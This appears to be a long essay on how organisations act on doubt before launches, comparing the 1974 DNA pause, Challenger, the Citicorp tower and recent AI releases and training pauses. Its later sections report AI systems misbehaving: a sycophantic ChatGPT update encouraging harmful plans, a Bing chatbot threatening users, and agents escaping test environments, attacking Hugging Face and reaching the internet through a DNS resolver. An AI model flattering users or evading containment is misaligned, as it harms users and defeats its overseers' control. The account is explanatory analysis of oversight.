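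Yet the heavier users also reported better code. Both reports could be accurate if AI improves the average change but lets people make more changes than they can properly check. Or people may judge code by how tidy it looks. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". The survey describes the tools of 2025, and both the tools and the checks have changed since.

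### When biologists stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that putting new genes into laboratory bacteria might create new diseases (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. No law backed the request, but researchers appear to have respected it.

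This is an unusually clear case of researchers acting on their own doubts, because the people asking for the pause wanted to do the experiments themselves. Berg had already postponed one of his.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits on genetic engineering*). The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed rules in June 1976.

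The rules relied on two kinds of barrier. Laboratories had four levels of physical containment, from P1, little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Riskier experiments also needed bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Roy Curtiss, who attended the meeting, developed one such strain. It depended on nutrients that the human gut doesn't supply, and bile killed it.

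Scientists then tested whether the feared accident could happen. A team at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less likely than the virus itself to infect the mice. Other studies suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily turn into an epidemic germ. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

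James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, soon came to think the pause had been a mistake. The best evidence for his view is that no known epidemic followed after the NIH relaxed the rules and researchers did a vast number of experiments with lighter precautions. The pause therefore probably prevented very little harm from ordinary experiments. It may still have been a good decision, because nobody could have known this in 1974, and a seven-month delay was worth accepting to start finding out.

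The rules that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to go to a high-security laboratory in England to try to copy the human insulin gene, and contamination ruined the experiment.

People also disagree about the pause's effect on politics. Philip Abelson, editor of the journal *Science*, feared that the meeting would alarm the public and lead to restrictive rules, according to *Asilomar Returns*. He was partly right, since in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. But Congress never passed a law on the subject, and Berg thought the scientists' openness had earned them the public's trust.

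Fiftieth-anniversary assessments of the 1975 Asilomar conference dealt more with who gets to decide than with the risk of disease. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, finds the meeting's legacy in its model of scientific self-regulation rather than in its particular rules. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups took no part in 1975, so the people who would have caught any new disease had little say in the precautions. Scientists, historians and others met again at Asilomar in February 2025. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that they could not agree on a joint statement. That is a fair criticism of the 2025 meeting, but it is little evidence of whether the 1975 one worked.

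Berg himself doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 approach, warning in a 2008 *Nature* essay that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, mentions that scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended in 1975, but most attendees were academics, who had no product to launch.

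### What people did with the time

The biologists' pause ended when they had agreed on precautions, and the later rules loosened as results came in. An FDA deadline ends a review on a set date, whether or not questions about the label remain. To address this with little added delay overall, Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators put some of the drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before final approval. The extra time would then go to the drugs most likely to need it, and reviewers would have a specific task to do in that time.

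Who does the checking also matters. DORA recommends that companies replace most board approvals with review by a colleague and automatic tests that run while the engineers work. A colleague who understands the code is more likely to spot a fault than a manager reading a form, and the author can fix it the same day. But colleagues can share a blind spot, as the crew of Snorre A did. The FDA's advisory committees are outsiders, like approval boards, but they seem worth waiting for because their members know the subject and have the evidence in front of them. A reviewer needs the knowledge to find a fault, enough time to look, and the power to delay the work if they find one, while being outside the team is probably neither a strength nor a weakness in itself.

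The NIH's mouse experiment tested the danger in a way that a board with no rejections does not, because the mice could have fallen ill. If they had, the agency would have had a strong reason to tighten its rules. An AI company that delays a model can run a similar test by asking people to try to make the model cause the harm the company fears.

AI developers would have more trouble copying the biologists' smaller steps. The biologists used weakened bacteria, so they could keep learning while an escape was unlikely to do harm. AI developers have no containment they can trust as much, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

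## Why do doubts inside an organisation fail to stop a launch?

In several well-documented cases, doubts failed because the doubters had to prove that something would go wrong, and the people they had to convince were responsible for meeting a deadline. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the evening before it broke apart, but were overruled. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT despite its testers' misgivings. But doubts sometimes succeed, as when an engineer who came to doubt the strength of a finished New York skyscraper got it reinforced.

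### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept the gas in, but the cold that morning had made them too stiff to close the gap in time.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

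NASA's range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that very careful inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

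The shuttle's own record did little to settle the matter. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme, and the 24 before it had all come home. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of that happening was still high:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

Someone who initially gave each estimate a 50% chance of being right should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. Feynman gathered some of the engineers' estimates after the accident, when they may have been more pessimistic than before. But by the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

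### The evening before the launch

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall well below freezing overnight. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers that evening. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained why they thought the cold would slow the O-rings down. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch.

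NASA's managers disputed the evidence. Gas had leaked badly past the seals on the 53°F flight, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, said the data didn't show that temperature mattered. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

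Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Jerald Mason, one of the most senior managers, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody on the line spoke up, according to Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

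Boisjoly later told the commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said that before earlier flights, the contractor had needed to show that launching was safe. Lund described much the same reversal in his testimony.

Reversing the burden of proof probably decided the matter, because neither side could have met it. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data that existed before the launch to estimate that there was at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure of the joints at 31°F. With a risk of that size, the engineers could not have proved that the launch would fail, and NASA could not have shown that it was safe.

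Dalal and his colleagues also estimated that waiting for a temperature of 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. In this unusual case, a delay would have made the launch much safer even if nobody had used the time to make changes.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. They showed NASA only the flights on which the joints had suffered damage. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged joints, compared with three of about twenty in warmer weather. That comparison would have been hard to prepare in a few hours, with a launch due the next morning.

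NASA had already postponed the flight several times and had scheduled 15 flights for the year. Managers needn't have been reckless to launch under this schedule. They knew that waiting would delay them further, whereas an accident was only a possibility, and they had accepted that risk on two dozen flights. They also kept the argument among themselves. The commission found that the senior officials who gave final approval didn't know about the teleconference, so the people with the most power to stop the launch never heard the doubts.

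### How damage became acceptable

The doubts about the joint were much older than the teleconference. O-rings had come back eroded from several flights, although the design didn't allow for any erosion. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed when cut, and officials called this a "safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term "safety factor". If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

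Feynman found that NASA had similarly loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. The original rule was that a part had to run without failing for twice as long as it would be used. Inspectors then found cracks in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for their use at 1,375 seconds. To still claim a safety margin, it counted a blade as failed only if it broke, not if it cracked. Feynman conceded that regular inspection might have kept the engines safe, but later experiments produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds.

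In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". People see a result the design didn't predict, analyse it, decide the risk is acceptable, and then treat the result as normal. A group can lose its doubts this way without anyone refuting them, and the next surprise has to be much worse to alarm anyone.

Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's review procedures at every step, and that Thiokol's own engineers had helped to approve the earlier flights. She rejected the popular explanation that the managers had broken the rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives. She also thought their behaviour during the teleconference was fairly ordinary, because NASA reviewers always attacked the data, and the engineers' data looked weak that night.

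Others put more weight on misconduct. After an earlier flight came back with serious damage, NASA had formally restricted launches until someone dealt with the joint, but Mulloy had waived the restriction for one flight after another. The commission criticised these waivers and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to please a major customer. McDonald argued in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), that the launch broke with normal practice. Thiokol had never shown that its boosters worked below 40°F.

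Enforcing the rules would have saved the crew if the rules were good and managers broke them. If Vaughan is right, enforcement would have changed little, because the rules themselves let people approve a bit more damage each time. Her explanation is convincing for the years before the accident, and NASA's written record of each change to its turbine blade standard supports it. It is less convincing for the final evening, when managers overrode engineers who had asked them not to launch, which several people present found extraordinary.

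The idea is also easier to apply in hindsight. Every complicated machine sometimes behaves unexpectedly, and if engineers grounded a spacecraft after every surprise, it would never fly. Feynman's test, whether anyone understands the cause, is more useful. Engineers can accept a known, stable kind of wear, but they shouldn't accept erosion that comes and goes for unknown reasons, however many flights have survived it.

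### LeMessurier's tower

The best-known story of an engineer who acted on doubt is about William LeMessurier, structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp Center in New York, which opened in 1977. The tower stands on four huge columns. LeMessurier put one under the middle of each side, rather than at the corners, and diagonal steel braces carry the wind's force down to them.

In 1978, after questions from a student, he recalculated the effect of winds that strike the building diagonally. He had also learned that the builders, with his firm's approval, had bolted the joints in the braces instead of using the stronger welds in his design. By his new figures, diagonal winds increased the load on some of the bolted joints by 160%. He and an expert on wind worked out that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would come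 about once in 16 years, and hurricane season was approaching.

LeMessurier later said that he had considered keeping quiet, and even suicide. Instead, he told his insurers, the architect and Citicorp's chairman, and within weeks welders were working through the nights to attach heavy steel plates over the joints. A hurricane threatened the city before the work was finished, but it moved out to sea.

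Luck aside, LeMessurier had several advantages over Boisjoly. The design was his own, so nobody could easily tell him he had misunderstood it. He could put a frightening number on the risk and offer a repair that let the tenants stay. The approaching storms also put pressure on Citicorp to act, whereas NASA's schedule put pressure on managers to launch.

LeMessurier may have overestimated the danger. About forty years later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled the Citicorp building with modern methods and found that diagonal winds were less of a threat than his calculations had implied. They recommended examining whether the building had needed the repairs at all. Even if Citicorp spent millions of dollars on unnecessary repairs, the decision was plainly right given what LeMessurier knew in 1978.

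LeMessurier's secrecy is harder to defend. Citicorp's public statements suggested that the work was only a precaution, and a newspaper strike helped keep reporters away. City officials and the Red Cross planned for an evacuation, but the people who lived and worked nearby didn't know they might have to leave. Most engineers and most of the public learned of the problem from a 1995 *New Yorker* article. Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, objected that the secrecy had misled people about a danger to their lives and kept a useful lesson from the profession for 17 years. The public account also comes largely from LeMessurier himself, so it may flatter him.

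### An update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT gave it.

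OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

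Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process did not include a test for it.

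OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the company hadn't told them to look for. Managers then had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. They launched it, which OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

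OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the company had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested it by asking whether users liked it. A flaw that pleases users will pass such a test and may even raise the score. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it could reveal problems that the users' approval did not.

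But it's hard to know how much a company should trust a feeling. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger of launching in the cold, and could only say it was a move "away from goodness". Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about 6 bad ones and 9 good ones. Cancelling all 15 would waste a lot of good work, but since 40% of them are bad, it seems well worth spending a few days on each to find out what is bothering the testers.

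Those figures are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't include real ones, such as how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. The company also wrote the account knowing how this update had turned out, which makes the testers' hints look clearer than they probably were at the time.

OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. The sycophancy tests are probably the most valuable of these changes, because a delay without them might have produced only more evidence that users liked being flattered.

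### Testing against a release date

These rules apply to launches, but OpenAI's next serious failure happened before one. Months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

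Testing is a way to act on doubt, but the release date limited how carefully the company could test, and the test itself caused the harm. The employees asked for better monitoring, which would have been useful whether or not the models misbehaved.

Better monitoring might well have helped. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An alarm is much easier to build for something that has already happened, so the real warning would probably have been shorter or less clear. Even a few hours would have given somebody the chance to shut the agents down.

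Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, says OpenAI should replace its management. That may be premature, because we don't know how many other warnings the executives received about problems that never happened. Still, twenty Democratic members of Congress have pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter about its security. A company would need to keep track of its staff's warnings to learn how good they are.

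The complaint also went to the wrong kind of person, because executives who have promised a model by a certain date will find it hard to judge a request that might make them miss it. According to a summary of the newspaper's report by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't deeply involved. If so, Brockman's and Stuckey's views matter more here than Altman's remark about being a little bit scared.

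One remedy would be to let any worried employee stop a launch, but vetoes add up. Suppose 20 people each have one, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound launches. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will stop most of the sound launches:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The commanders of the Carl Vinson could stop flying for one lost tool because they knew they could resolve the doubt by searching the deck. An AI company could similarly let a single objection start a short check with a clear end, run by somebody who isn't responsible for the release date. Only the result of the check could stop the launch.

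### Fears about models that nobody has released

Employees at AI companies have worried about their work for years. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concerns among workers at leading companies. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about half of them anonymous, published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who make risks public after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

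Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, those models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some employees expect to find a solution, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and employees who know about the models fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

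The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, which is a lot for a news story. They seem to know about models that outsiders can't examine. But they are not a random sample of staff, and "many" could mean a tenth of employees or most of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and mentioned a recent delay in pretraining. The spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

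This last remark is right, and it exposes a gap in how companies deal with doubt. Before a public launch, there is usually a meeting where somebody can object. Internal use can grow a little at a time, with no single decision for a doubter to oppose, much as NASA came to accept a little more O-ring erosion on each flight. Both companies are already using unreleased models for research, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Employees' doubts may be helping to delay the models' release, or the models may simply not be ready.

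### What speaking up costs

After the Challenger accident, Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission about the teleconference, and Thiokol moved both of them to lesser work. McDonald got his position back after members of Congress objected, and he later led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he went on sick leave and never returned to the company. Neither man suffered much for objecting during the teleconference, when it might have saved the crew, but anyone at Thiokol who saw how they were treated afterwards had a reason to keep quiet next time.

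People at OpenAI may now have a similar reason, though the facts are in dispute. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang coined the term "pacing", which AI employees took up in their Pacing the Frontier statement.

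OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave few details in public. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Constantin mentions a report that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation.

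The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say they acted within the company's norms, which staff were still working out during an unprecedented investigation. Korbak says he got nothing in writing and was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang lost her job over opening an executive's email. She says she had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

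Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct in the best light. Using disappearing messages doesn't show what anybody shared, and plenty of people use them for privacy, though it looks bad. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken rules that the company had often let people break, and the company may have enforced them this time because it had lost patience with how much the researchers told outsiders.

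The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which account is true. People decide whether to speak up by guessing from what they can see what will happen to them. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September can end a career in October, nobody who remains knows what is allowed. OpenAI told its staff in a memo that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. A clear written rule about what employees may tell outside evaluators, which the researchers also asked for, would reassure people more than either statement.

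Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. The dismissed researchers fear that they have, but they no longer work there and cannot see for themselves. Surveys of nuclear sites suggest that the fear is worth taking seriously, because sites where workers felt able to raise concerns had fewer emergency shutdowns the following year.

Outside evaluators could make employees' silence less dangerous, because they can look at the records themselves and don't depend on the company for a career. In September Altman promised to give such evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to offer less. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*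 (2026). The company may have started small for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. But evaluators who see only what the company chooses to show them will have trouble finding the doubts employees are afraid to voice.

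## Have AI leaders who voiced doubt released more cautiously?

Leaders who warn about AI have sometimes released it more cautiously, but their warnings are a poor guide to how they will treat any particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives often warn of catastrophe, have both held models back. Yet Elon Musk had been warning about AI for over a decade when his company xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. And Meta, whose chief executive once called such warnings irresponsible, held back a model because its researchers hadn't had time to test it properly.

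### What the leaders said

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped found OpenAI that December. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". By the summer of 2026 he had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

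Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In January 2026 he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In a passage quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," and he doubted that our institutions were mature enough to use it. In September 2026 he said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

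Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Time* magazine in January 2023 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". That May, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, and he registered xAI as a company the same month. In October 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%.

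In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios and called this "pretty irresponsible". By July 2025 he had moved somewhat towards their view, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

In these statements, AI leaders mostly talk about AI in general and rarely say what their own companies will do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within about six months of the statement on extinction. These releases don't make the signatories hypocrites, since the statement contained no call to stop, and each of them may sincerely believe that the world is safer with his company in the lead. To tell whether their doubts made them more cautious, we have to look at particular releases.

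### What the companies did

| Decision | What worried the company | What it did | Length of delay | Use of the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Released larger and larger versions in stages | Almost nine months | Studied misuse with universities, built a detector | Little sign of misuse |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Harmful and false answers | Tested and retrained the model before launch | About six months | Outside experts attacked the model | Fewer bad answers, though users soon found ways round the safeguards |
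| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Nothing it made public | Launched | None known | None known | Safety report six weeks later |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, 2025) | Nobody can recall published weights | Postponed publication | About three weeks | More safety tests | Published the weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at finding security flaws | Gave access only to selected organisations | At least two months | Let them look for flaws in their software | A later Mythos model broke rules in a test |
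| Training pause (OpenAI, summer 2026) | Agents that attack outsiders, and a new model's hacking skill | Paused part of training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Strengthened test environments and monitoring | Another escape and a second pause |
| Training pause (Anthropic, disclosed September 2026) | Unauthorised actions in tests | Paused training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Built automatic blocks, restricted internet access | Promised access to outside evaluators |
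| Next model (Anthropic, November 2026) | Theft of weights, alignment, weak misuse filters | Delayed pretraining, paused general releases | At least six weeks for pretraining, no fixed end for releases | Moved staff to safety and security | Too early to know |

GPT-2, which wrote passages of text from a prompt, is the earliest of these. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, and didn't publish the full one until November. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper that described it.

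In the meantime, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full version. So the delay produced information relevant to the decision. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but many of its flags could still be wrong. If one article in 100 came from the model, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 16% of the flagged articles would be the model's work.

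OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer scientists had published their own copy of the full model by August, so the staged release probably prevented very little harm. But like the biologists in 1974, OpenAI couldn't have known that beforehand, and the delay had few downsides.

OpenAI finished the first version of GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months making it safer, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tried to provoke unsafe behavior. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. Because the tests compared two different models, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the six months of extra work.

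GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that made it more helpful and better behaved. That training also made the probabilities it assigned to its answers less accurate.

OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, did not take the same care. It put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI officially launched the model, and the chatbot threatened some users and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife.

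Hassabis's company has been more cautious with some releases than others. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, its most capable model, then held it back for two months to finish safety checks. In March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and didn't publish a safety report for about three weeks. As far as outsiders can tell, Hassabis hadn't become less worried between the two releases.

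### Two launches in one week

Musk shows the sharpest contrast between words and decisions. On 8 July 2025, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI launched Grok 4 the next evening. At the launch, Musk said he had sometimes worried about whether such intelligence would be good for humanity. He thought it most likely would be, but if not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

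xAI may have been more careful than it looked. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But outsiders saw no results until August, and nothing suggests that Musk's fears or the previous day's posts moved the launch by an hour.

Two days after that launch, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first language model with public weights since GPT-2. He wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, since anyone with the weights could try the same thing. It judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk, and published the weights in early August. The test was a sensible use of about three weeks because it imitated the misuse OpenAI feared, and the company could still have withheld the weights.

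Altman and Musk had both described AI as a threat to humanity. Unlike Musk, Altman, or somebody at his company, had a specific doubt about a specific model and a test that could address it. Altman's general fears didn't ensure this, because three months earlier OpenAI had launched the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' misgivings.

A specific doubt can also stop a release at a company whose leader plays down the danger. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, its researchers held back one of the four sizes because they hadn't had enough time to test how it behaved under attack. Meta still released the weights of the other three, which it could not undo, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private. Zuckerberg's confidence may well have influenced Meta's choice, but the company also had a commercial reason to give its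 models away, since it earned its money from advertising.

Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what it had found the model could do. On 7 April 2026, Axios reports, the company revealed that the model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software, which gave them a head start on attackers if they repaired what it found.

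### Pausing after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

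Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's slowdown in model training was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI wouldn't tell reporters when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The reason for the pause is also a little unclear. Altman said the break-in had forced it. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI had rated Astra a critical cybersecurity risk and had promised in its written rules to pause at that rating. Altman presented the decision as voluntary, writing that OpenAI believed the whole field would have to coordinate but "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI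 pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra early that month. On 20 September, an agent in another test reached a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. It sent the chatbot questions through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up website addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models.

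Kahn concludes that the first round of improvements was insufficient, and it clearly was, but it may still have helped. In July thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds had joined in the attack, whereas OpenAI described only one agent in September. Until the September incident, the company had also admitted to dozens of incidents from before 20 July but none from after that date. However, it ran less training for part of the later period, and it may have missed some incidents. The research firm Transluce reported signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

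OpenAI said the second pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system again by having people attack it. Like the NIH's mouse experiment, this test could produce a bad result.

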